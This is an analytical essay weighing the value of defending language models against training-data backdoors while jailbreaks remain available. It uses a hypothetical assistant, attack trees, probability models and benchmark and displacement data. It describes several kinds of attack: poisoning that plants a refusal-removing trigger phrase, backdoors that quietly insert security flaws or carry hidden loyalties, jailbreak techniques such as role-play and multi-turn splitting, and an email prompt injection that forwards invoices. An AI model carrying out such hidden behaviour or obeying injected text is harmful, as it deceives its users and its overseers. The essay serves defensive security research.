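# Does defending AI models against backdoors have value while jailbreaks remain easy?

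## What backdoors and jailbreaks are, and why one might make the other irrelevant

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into an AI model and that stays hidden until a chosen condition is met. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model. Both attacks apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, but researchers have mostly studied them separately and developed separate defences. Defending against backdoors is laborious because a developer has to track and screen what goes into training, then audit the finished model for behaviour designed to appear almost never. If any user can jailbreak the same model in an afternoon, a sceptic may reasonably ask what that work achieves.

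### How a model is trained, and where refusals come from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous amount of text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this text as low in quality and large in quantity, since most of it comes raw from the internet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, would need 11 trillion tokens, which is more than any team of people could read. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, including harmful text such as a recipe for poison.

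Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using datasets that are far smaller, more carefully made and mostly private. People write ideal answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those. Other people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant learns to refuse at this stage, because some of the sample requests are harmful and training rewards a polite refusal.

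Companies publish little about the exact mix of their training data. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes what Claude Sonnet 5.5 was trained on as a proprietary blend of public internet text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, possibly with some data from users who allowed it. Whether data is public or private affects who could tamper with it. A stranger can publish a web page but will usually need insider access or a break-in to reach a post-training set.

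Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the assistant's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful material. A company can ship the assistant without the classifier, or the classifier without the assistant. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights in two configurations. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners who defend critical software, and Fable 5 is for everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 in areas where its classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do. Someone who wants forbidden help from a well-protected model may therefore have to get past both its trained refusals and its classifiers.

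### One model, attacked in different ways

Suppose a company trains an assistant called Heron and sells it to businesses, whose staff use it to read email and write code.

A customer asks Heron for working ransomware, and Heron refuses. The customer asks it to play a character who ignores all rules, then tries the request in a little-used language, and finally spreads it over a dozen harmless-looking messages. The last attempt works, which makes it a jailbreak. The jailbreak doesn't change the model, and every other customer still gets the same refusals. If the method also gets Heron to comply with most other forbidden requests about malware, it is a universal jailbreak.

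Tricks like these can work because post-training teaches a model to refuse without deleting what it learned earlier. NIST attributes one large family of jailbreaks to disguised requests that the model can easily understand but that its safety training didn't cover. Another family exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by ordering it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes.

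Prompt injection has a different victim. An accountant at one of the client firms asks Heron to summarise the morning's email. One message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward all unpaid invoices to an outside address, and Heron does so. The accountant's own request was perfectly innocent. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as one run of text, and the model may treat a sentence in an email as though its user had typed it. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks that users type themselves. Here the term means only the hidden kind.)

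Suppose that, months before Heron's release, somebody secretly added examples to its post-training data. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set. Each harmful request appears twice. One copy contains a secret phrase, say "copper lantern nine", and is paired with an answer that complies in full. The other copy lacks the phrase and is paired with a refusal. Training on these pairs makes Heron's refusals depend on the phrase. The examples with refusals are needed too, because they keep Heron looking normal to anyone who tests it without knowing the phrase. Adding the examples is called data poisoning, the resulting hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

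Data poisoning and backdoors can occur separately. An attacker can poison data to shift a model's behaviour everywhere, with no trigger. An attacker who controls the training process can also plant a backdoor without poisoning data, by altering the training procedure itself. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this model poisoning in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Data poisoning can also fail, because later stages of training can overwrite what an attacker put into earlier ones (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*).

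An attacker who plants a backdoor turns a clean model M into a backdoored model M′. On an ordinary input x, the attacker wants M′(x) to be indistinguishable from M(x), so that nobody grows suspicious. On T(x), the same input with the trigger present, the attacker wants M′ to produce the bad behaviour. A jailbreaker leaves M unchanged and searches for an unusual input z for which M(z) is harmful. The backdoor attacker therefore does the work during training and knows in advance which input will succeed, if the poisoning worked, whereas the jailbreaker does the work after training and relies on flaws that nobody planted.

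Triggers can be ordinary features of an input as well as passwords. The earliest attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf", but Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers that consist of a sentence's grammatical structure, and attacks that activate on every input about politics. The worked example in *Patcher* puts a date, "Current year: 2026", in front of a request for help with poaching jaguars. A secret phrase has no effect until somebody who knows it types it, but a date, a topic or a particular kind of codebase can activate a backdoor during other people's ordinary work.

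### What an attacker would want a backdoor for

A backdoor is a mechanism that people use for two different purposes, which discussions often conflate. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues define a backdoored model as one conditioned to respond in a particular way to a trigger. Their examples include both a model that stops refusing harmful requests and a model that favours a particular entity.

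The copper-lantern phrase is meant to remove refusals. Anyone who types it gets a helpful-only model, one that follows all instructions, and can then ask for the ransomware. Gao and colleagues call this a jailbreak backdoor and describe it as a universal override, because the attacker does not choose a particular bad output at training time and the trigger works even for harmful topics that never appeared in the poisoned data. The backdoor benefits the person who types the phrase. Other customers notice nothing, but what that person does with the answers may later harm them or anyone else.

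The other purpose is to make the model act against the people who use it. Imagine that Heron writes sound code for everyone except programmers working on payment systems, for whom it occasionally leaves out a security check. These programmers typed no password and wanted no forbidden help. They asked for working code and got code that only looks correct. Published attacks of this kind include code assistants that suggest insecure code and models that slant their answers on a chosen subject. Ponomarenko and Kerschbaum (2026) observe that an attacker who wants slanted answers may be the company that built the model, which has much more control over the training data than an outsider would. The most ambitious version is a secret loyalty. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* says the difference is that the attacker plants a general goal of advancing somebody's interests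 and leaves the model to choose the specific actions.

The two purposes differ in how much harm they threaten and perhaps also in how hard they are to stop. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, ranks the attacks that could matter most once AI systems do AI research at the level of human experts. It puts models with a hidden allegiance at the top and describes a password that merely removes refusals as "a lot less worrying", but adds that the password "may be much harder to defend against". The ranking is a judgement about models more capable than those that existed when it was written. If it is even roughly right, defensive effort may achieve least against the backdoor that most resembles a jailbreak.

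### The sceptical argument

The case against bothering with backdoors fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Attackers take the easiest route to the result they want.
2. Jailbreaks are easy.
3. A backdoor gives an attacker nothing that a jailbreak does not.

Therefore, defending models against backdoors prevents little harm.

Suppose the customer who wanted ransomware had paid someone to plant the copper-lantern phrase, and Heron's developer found the poisoned examples and deleted them. The customer tries the phrase, gets a refusal, and turns to role-play and repeated rewording. By evening the customer has the ransomware. The developer has changed how the attack happened and perhaps delayed it by a few hours. Security researchers call this shift to another route "displacement". If displacement is complete and easy, closing the first route prevents almost nothing.

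Some experimental evidence also supports the sceptic's case. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in a range of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then tried to recover the triggers with an algorithm that searched for text that switched off refusals. The search found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When they tested individual tokens, many that had nothing to do with the attack also made the models comply, so the trigger was only one of many ways to get past refusals. But the result probably overstates the sceptic's case, because the crude training that installed the backdoors also made the models markedly more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks.

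Premise 1 is the least troublesome. It is widely accepted in security and seems to hold for AI too. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025) argues that developers patch the specific mechanism of each attack but leave similar ones open, which makes new defences very easy to sidestep. Some attackers are ignorant or stubborn and will not take the easiest route, but few would bother to corrupt a training run for something they could get by typing a prompt. However, the premise is about routes to the *same* result, so it applies only where a jailbreak gives the attacker what the backdoor would have.

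Premise 2, that jailbreaks are easy, is open to dispute, and more so now than when the argument took shape. In early 2025 it was widely accepted. Rando and colleagues wrote then that newer models might be harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security had barely improved and most models would still produce harmful output under attack. NIST's review that year also found leading models still vulnerable to many known techniques. But ease of attack varies between systems and can change quickly, as it has for the related problem of prompt injection. On a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan with British and American government institutes, Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, and was 1.0% for the larger Opus 5.5. Those figures do not measure jailbreaks, and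 a model can resist hidden instructions in an email while still giving in to a persistent user. But given how much they changed, it is unsafe to assume that a judgement about models in general will still hold a year later.

How easy a jailbreak is also depends on who is attempting it and what they want. Getting a chatbot to produce an insult is easier than extracting detailed help with a biological weapon through classifiers built to block it. Classifiers can also obstruct an attacker who has a backdoor, because a password that switches off Heron's refusals does not automatically switch off a separate model monitoring the conversation. Forethought therefore counts getting past any classifiers as part of what an attacker with a refusal-removing backdoor has to achieve.

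Premise 3, that a backdoor offers nothing extra, can also be disputed, even for backdoors that only remove refusals. Gao and colleagues stress that such a backdoor persists in the model's parameters and works reliably without any search for the right prompt, whereas automated jailbreaks often need heavy computation for each request or depend on a prompt found on one model also working on another. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that adding a backdoor can make an attack more severe as well as stealthier. A sceptic can reply that these are only conveniences, since an attacker who takes longer to get the ransomware through a jailbreak still gets it. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much longer the jailbreak takes, which brings the dispute back to Premise 2.

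The reply is harder to make for backdoors aimed at a model's users. A jailbreak requires someone who wants the forbidden answer and will work to get it. The programmer at the payments company wants a secure login page, and will never type the prompt that gets Heron to write an insecure one. An attacker might get the same flaw into the code another way, such as through prompt injection, but that is a different argument, which depends on how easy those other methods are.

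The value of backdoor defence therefore depends on whether Premises 2 and 3 are both true of a given attacker and model. The sceptic's conclusion follows if they are, but not if jailbreaks are hard or the attacker wants something that no jailbreak provides.

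## How to calculate the value of closing one attack route while others stay open

The disputed premises of the sceptical argument are matters of degree. For someone who wants ransomware from Heron, a backdoor is nearly redundant if a jailbreak works nine times in ten, but not if it works one time in ten. To value a backdoor defence, a developer needs a way to combine several routes to the same result when the defence closes only one of them. Security engineers have long done this by asking what resources an attacker needs for each route.

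### Attack trees and the cheapest route

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they branch from an OR node. To eavesdrop on the combination, the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so these two steps branch from an AND node.

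Once every step has a price, the price of the whole attack follows by arithmetic. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since that is the branch a sensible attacker will take. An AND node costs the sum of its branches. If a jailbreak costs c_J, a backdoor costs c_B and either one gives the attacker the same thing, the attack costs

C = min(c_J, c_B).

The customer who wants ransomware from Heron can use either a jailbreak or a backdoor. At invented prices, the jailbreak takes $200 worth of somebody's time. The backdoor is an AND node, so the costs of its steps add up to $35,000: $30,000 to bribe a contractor who handles post-training data, $5,000 to write examples whose effect survives the rest of training, and nothing to type the phrase. The ransomware costs $200, the lower of the two totals. If the developer starts screening its training data, the bribe rises to $300,000 because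 the contractor has to disable the screening as well. The backdoor then costs $305,000, but the ransomware still costs $200, so the defence doesn't raise the cost for an attacker who can use both routes.

Defending the cheapest route helps until another route becomes cheaper. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, presumably because the thief hires thugs to threaten somebody instead. Raising the bribe by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of getting into the safe by only $40,000.

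Even that protection stops only some people. If the safe holds $100,000, a thief who expects to keep all of it will still break in when the cost of doing so rises from $20,000 to $60,000. Raising the cost of an attack deters only attackers who stand to gain more than the old cost but less than the new one, so a small increase may deter many hobbyists without deterring a criminal gang.

A sceptic about backdoor defences could borrow another of Schneier's examples. In the 1990s, users of PGP, an email encryption program, worried about whether their RSA keys should be 1024 or 2048 bits long. But an attacker could have read their messages much more easily by installing a program that recorded their keystrokes than by breaking either key. Schneier compares lengthening the key to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

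Attackers can get around a backdoor defence by jailbreaking the model if both attacks are branches of the same tree, but often they aren't. Schneier draws a separate tree for each of the attacker's goals. The tree for "Get Heron to write ransomware for me" has a jailbreak branch, but the tree for "Get a security flaw into the payment code that other people ask Heron for" does not. The second tree has other branches, such as prompt injection or bribing a programmer, and a developer would have to estimate what those cost before concluding that a backdoor is the cheapest.

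The tree also changes with the attacker. Schneier writes that bored graduate students seldom resort to bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison. A defender should therefore cross off the branches that a particular attacker cannot or will not use, then find the cheapest one left. The cheapest route for any attacker may not be the one the most dangerous attacker will take.

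### When an attack might fail

If we compare only prices, a small difference can decide whether a backdoor matters at all. A $201 backdoor is irrelevant when jailbreaks cost $200, but it becomes the only route that matters if the prices are swapped. Prices also leave out the chance that an attack fails. Later training may erase the effect of the poisoned examples, and an attacker may give up before finding a working jailbreak. Schneier notes that the nodes of an attack tree can carry probabilities as well as prices, and including them makes the calculated value change more gradually.

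Let p be the probability that the backdoor works for a given attacker, and q the probability that at least one of the other routes works. Assume for now that the attacker tries everything and that the routes succeed or fail independently. The attacker fails only if the backdoor fails and everything else fails too, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). With the backdoor available, the chance of success is

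1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

Without the backdoor it is q. The difference is

p − pq = p(1 − q).

Removing a backdoor lowers the attacker's chance of success by the probability that the backdoor works and every other route fails. In any other case, removing it makes no difference, because the attacker either fails anyway or gets the same result by another route.

Here are the results for a backdoor that works 30% of the time.

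| Chance that another route works (q) | Success with the backdoor available | Success without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 90% | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |

The rows differ only in how well the attacker can do without the backdoor. The reliability of the backdoor, and of the defence that removes it, stays constant. At q = 0.9 the defence prevents about one in thirty of the attacks that would have succeeded, and at q = 0.1 it prevents nearly three-quarters of them.

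Estimating q from a single attempt can make it too low. An attacker who tries five independent alternative routes, each with a 20% chance of working, has a 67% chance of succeeding with at least one. A jailbreak that works on one try in twenty has about a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries. A chat user can often make 50 tries unless the developer notices and closes the account. Patching one jailbreak may barely lower q if similar ones remain.

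Closing all the other routes while leaving the backdoor open reduces the attacker's chance of success by q(1 − p). With p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, that is 63 percentage points. Closing only the backdoor reduces it by 3 points, and closing everything reduces it by 93. The two separate reductions add up to 27 points less than 93 because in 27% of cases the attacker could succeed through either the backdoor or another route, so only closing both prevents the harm.

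Backdoor defence therefore becomes more valuable as jailbreaks become harder. If better safeguards reduced q from 0.9 to 0.1, removing this backdoor would become nine times as valuable, even if the backdoor and the defence stayed the same. A developer who expects q to fall has to choose between building the defence early and waiting. The security economists Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore have modelled this type of decision.

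### What weakest-link theory adds

Economists found a similar structure in public goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that what a community gets can depend on the sum of its members' contributions, on the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or on the largest (the best-shot rule). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences. A single wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point does, while with several walls, one behind another, protection depends on the highest.

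An attack tree with an OR node at the top resembles the single wall. The theory also describes how the people building the wall will behave. Under the weakest-link rule, none of them gains by working harder than the person who works least, so they all match that person. Varian shows that a group can therefore get stuck at any of many levels of effort, including none.

Suppose one team at Heron's developer works on backdoors and another on jailbreaks, and the attackers they worry about can use either route. If the jailbreak team does very little, the backdoor team can correctly say that its own work would be wasted. The jailbreak team can then say the same, because the backdoors remain open. Yet both teams would prefer that both worked. The sceptical argument about backdoors is sound advice for a team while the other does little, but it doesn't show how to reach the outcome both prefer. In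 Varian's model, they reach it if one side acts first and the other can see it, because the follower then finds it worthwhile to match the leader's effort. Real teams would find matching harder, since a month's work on jailbreaks may achieve far less or far more than a month's work on data screening.

Varian also finds that when some people find it harder than others to take care, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because everyone takes only as much care as the person who finds it hardest. A developer that buys post-training data from 30 contractors may be in this position, since an attacker can poison the data by getting past only the most careless contractor.

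In a related model, which *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* calls the "weakest target" game, attackers choose between victims. A developer can protect itself by being slightly harder to attack than its competitors, but the attack may land on one of them instead. If it does, the developer's own calculation will include a benefit that society as a whole doesn't get.

### Adding up different attackers

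A single p and q describe one kind of attacker, and a model sold to the public will have many kinds. The value of a defence is the sum of what it achieves against each:

benefit = Σ N × H × p × e × (1 − q).

For each group, N is the number of attempts, counting one attacker's whole campaign as one attempt, and H is the harm if an attempt succeeds. The defence's effectiveness, e, is the fraction by which it reduces p. A defence that stops half of all backdoors has e = 0.5.

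This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm. Group A is the many customers who want forbidden help from Heron. Each does modest harm, hardly any have access to a working backdoor, and their jailbreaks usually succeed. Group B is a single saboteur who wants to put flaws in other people's payment code and has no way to do it without a backdoor.

| | Attempts (N) | Harm (H) | Backdoor works (p) | Another route works (q) | Effectiveness (e) | Benefit |
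|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

Group B accounts for 99% of the benefit, even though Group A does most of the damage. The defence reduces Group B's expected harm from 10 units to 5, while Group A's stays at about 90. This halves the harm from the saboteur, and the developer may have no other defence against it. But total harm falls by only about 5%, so anyone who looked only at the total might conclude that the defence was hardly worth having.

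Averaging the groups before calculating gives a badly wrong answer. Across all 101 attempts, the average harm is about 1.5, the average p is about 0.012 and the average q is about 0.89. With these averages the formula gives a benefit of roughly 0.1, about one-fiftieth of the true figure of 5.05. The result is wrong because averaging loses the fact that the same attacker has high harm, a usable backdoor and no alternatives. Much of the intuitive appeal of the sceptic's case may come from such averaging, because a typical attacker can use a jailbreak.

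Group B's larger benefit in this example depends on guesses about a rare event, so the example does not prove that real saboteurs matter more than real ransomware customers. If the saboteur had an even chance of succeeding some other way, the benefit would fall from 5 to 2.5. If the harm were also 5 units rather than 50, the benefit would fall to 0.25, which is still five times Group A's but might no longer justify the defence. A developer can estimate Group A's numbers from its own logs of blocked requests, but it has no comparable data on an attacker who has never been caught and may not exist.

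### When the routes are not independent

The expression p(1 − q) is exact only if the backdoor's success is independent of whether the other routes would succeed. Otherwise, the reduction is p(1 − r), where r is the probability that some other route would work *in cases where the backdoor would have worked*.

A shared obstacle can make r much larger than q. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a backdoor gets past Heron's refusals 60% of the time and jailbreaks do so 90% of the time. A safeguard classifier then blocks half of all ransomware answers, and it blocks the same answers whichever route the attacker used. Overall, the backdoor succeeds 30% of the time and jailbreaks 45%. With those figures, p(1 − q) predicts that removing the backdoor would reduce success by 16.5 points. But removing it changes the outcome only when the classifier lets the answer through, the backdoor gets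 past the refusals and the jailbreaks don't. This happens 3% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1), so the actual reduction is 3 points. The simple formula overstates the benefit more than fivefold because it counts impossible cases in which the classifier blocks an answer obtained by a jailbreak but allows the same answer obtained through the backdoor.

Organisations that leave one kind of access open also seem more likely to leave another open. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked what outsiders could reach. Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases and query the model in 39.5%. They could do both in 4.7% of cases, compared with the 2.6% or so expected if the two kinds of access were unrelated. However, only about 18 respondents reported open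 training data, and the survey figures describe access rather than successful attacks.

In the extreme case, one kind of access makes another attack pointless. Grosse and colleagues give the example of model stealing, in which an attacker sends a model many queries to build a copy. In 4.1% of their sample, outsiders who could have done this could also reach the model itself, so they had no need to build a copy. Similarly, someone who can download Heron's weights and retrain them to stop refusing doesn't need a secret phrase that does the same. For that attacker r is close to 1, and removing the backdoor achieves almost nothing, however reliable the backdoor was.

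There is also reason to expect r to be *smaller* than q, at least for people who actually plant backdoors. Few attackers would go to that trouble for something they could get with a prompt, so those who do are likely to be people for whom the other routes work poorly. A q estimated from misuse in general would be too high for them, and the formula would understate the defence's value. When planting a backdoor also makes a model easier to jailbreak, as it did for Hughes and colleagues, preventing the backdoor also makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed.

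A developer who knows p and q but not how the routes are related can still bound the reduction. It is at most the smaller of p and 1 − q, and at least p − q or zero, whichever is larger. With p = 0.3, the reduction is between 0 and 10 percentage points if q = 0.9, and between 20 and 30 if q = 0.1. Dependence between the routes can therefore change the answer a good deal, but this backdoor defence will still achieve little if the alternatives nearly always work, and will still be worth something if they nearly always fail.

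### Whether blocked attackers really switch

The calculation so far assumes that attackers try every open route, but some may give up. Let s be the share of blocked attacks that succeed by another route, counting attackers who give up as failures. The reduction in the success rate is then p(1 − s). With p = 0.3 and alternatives that work 90% of the time, closing the backdoor reduces the success rate by 3 percentage points if every blocked attacker switches. If a third of blocked attacks succeed by another route, the reduction is 20 points. The sceptic's case depends on s being high, which is an empirical question. There is little direct evidence for AI, but researchers have studied displacement in terrorism and ordinary crime for decades.

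The best-known case is the metal detector, which American airports introduced in January 1973 and airports elsewhere introduced at about the same time. An early study by the economist William Landes estimated that without the detectors there would have been at least 2.7 more hijackings of American aircraft every quarter, and concluded that they were well worth their cost. But Landes counted only hijackings, so his study could not show whether hijackers turned to something else.

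In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) tested whether policies against some kinds of terrorist attack also changed how often other kinds occurred. They modelled quarterly counts of different kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 together, so that a change in one kind could affect the others, and checked whether the counts shifted when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

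Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, give the sizes of these effects. Metal detectors reduced hijackings by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-takings rose by about four a quarter at first and just over five in the longer run. For hostage-taking alone, s was therefore somewhere between a third and a little over 40%, so the detectors prevented more incidents than they displaced.

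The result looks much worse when the measure is casualties. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, an updated analysis found that incidents in which people were killed or injured rose by nearly nine a quarter in the short run and more than twelve in the long run. Hijackings before 2001 usually caused few casualties, and some of the attacks that replaced them caused more. The formula for the expected harm prevented should therefore be p(H − sH′), where H is the harm done by a successful backdoor attack and H′ is the harm done by the attack that replaces it. If sH′ is greater than H, closing the route increases the expected harm. An attacker who turns to jailbreaking after losing a backdoor will often be less dangerous, because repeated attempts leave traces that the developer can spot. But an insider who can no longer poison the data and steals the model instead could be more dangerous.

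A pooled analysis is less favourable to metal detectors, even without weighing casualties. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime prevention research, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined change was not statistically significant. That would put s at about 1, or complete displacement. But four of the five studies used data between 1968 and 1988, so they largely re-examine the same events. All five also depend on what happened around one date in 1973, so anything else that affected terrorism at about that time could have distorted the results. There is good evidence of some displacement, but the amount is very uncertain.

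The evidence from ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder or riskier to commit without trying to reform the offender. It found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement, with over 570 checks among them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports the results. Displacement showed up in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The closest parallel to swapping a backdoor for a jailbreak is tactical displacement, where offenders pursue the same crime by a different method. It appeared in 11 of 49 checks, or 22%.

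These percentages give the share of checks that found *any* sign of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that reappeared, so they are not estimates of s. Only 13 of the studies allowed a comparison between the amount of crime displaced and the amount prevented, and only for displacement to nearby places. On average, less crime moved than the measures had prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions. Displacement is also easy to miss, since a burglar who switches to internet fraud disappears from the local burglary figures.

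The difference between terrorism and ordinary crime probably comes more from the people involved than from the statistics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three things that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives and nearby opportunities. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket tightens security is unlikely to travel to a distant one. When banks in New York and Los Angeles made cash machines safer in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell, with no sign that the robbers had moved on to banks. A group that wants international attention for a political cause has much stronger reasons to find another way. Determined attackers also learn to defeat the barrier itself, so a defence's effectiveness, e, may decline over the years even if nobody switches routes. Gaibulloev and Sandler mention plastic guns and flammable liquids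 that metal detectors could not pick up.

By these criteria, the customer who wanted ransomware from Heron looks more like the terrorist than the shoplifter. Anyone who has paid to corrupt a training run is strongly motivated. They can try a jailbreak in the same chat window, and it may take no more skill than copying a prompt, since *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* notes that even bloggers have maintained lists of working jailbreaks for leading models. The low rates of displacement in ordinary crime are therefore a poor argument for the value of backdoor defences against this attacker. Unless jailbreaks often fail, s will be high and the sceptic will be nearly right. The saboteur who wanted flaws in payment code may be just as determined, but has to find a different way into other people's software, which could require access and skills that a data poisoner does not have.

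## When the attacker writes the prompt

The sceptic's argument is strongest when the attacker and the user are the same person. The customer who wants ransomware from Heron chooses every word of the prompt, can rephrase it after each refusal, and reads the answer. A secret phrase that switches off refusals helps this customer in much the same way as a good jailbreak. The value of removing the backdoor therefore depends mainly on q, the chance that the customer would have succeeded anyway. Several groups have measured something close to q.

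### How hard jailbreaks are in late 2026

The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks new models, often in cooperation with the companies that make them. Xander Davies, who leads the team, measures difficulty by the time his team needs to find a universal jailbreak, though he admits this measure is rough. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes because a public attack that the team already knew still worked on it. The second took more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the change as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse. Even so, the team had by then broken every system it had tested.

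Difficulty also varied with the type of request. Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse from one model, but only about ten minutes to get other harmful material from it. The latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more capable. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. If Davies is right, jailbreaks become hard only where a developer has chosen to invest in preventing them.

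In 2025, hacking was probably one of the easier subjects for the ransomware customer to jailbreak a model on. Some developers have since extended their protection to hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

The most detailed comparison between developers comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues attacked four leading models with the same jailbreaks. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 attacks at random and 500 with expert guidance. They tried each attack on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the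 requests in at least one of these domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The gap between the weak and strong models is wide. Expert guidance helped a lot against the weak models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. None of the attacks on the strong models were universal, with or without expert guidance.

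The Grok results also support Davies's point about investment. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, and sometimes did worse. Its weakest domain was hacking, with an estimated jailbreaking cost of $24.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that common tricks no longer work on the strongest models, but a skilled and well-equipped team can probably still jailbreak them. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, not methods that keep adjusting an attack in response to the model's behaviour. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method of this kind that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

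Newer models seem to follow the same pattern. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On Google's Gemini 4 Neon it was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. But a low chance per attempt can hide a much higher chance for someone who keeps the conversation going. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 closed models. Success against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from about 2% to 11%, and against GPT-5.4 from about 3% to 25%. Across all 15, longer attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. (Persistence didn't always help. Amazon's three Nova models held up better in the longer conversations.)

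Open-weight models are much easier to break. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% when jailbroken. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A jailbreak published for the previous version still worked unchanged.

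Anyone with a model's weights can also skip the jailbreak and train the model not to refuse. This took Murphy and colleagues about 15 minutes on average for small open-weight models, using data-centre chips.

### Going to another model

Poorly defended models also reduce the value of defending others. If Heron refuses, the customer can ask Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes this as a race in which the attacker tries one model after another until one complies, the attacker gives up, or somebody notices. In the attack tree, the goal is "get ransomware", and every model that can write it is another branch under the OR node. Even if Heron's developer made jailbreaks impossible and removed every backdoor, q would still be close to 1 for this customer.

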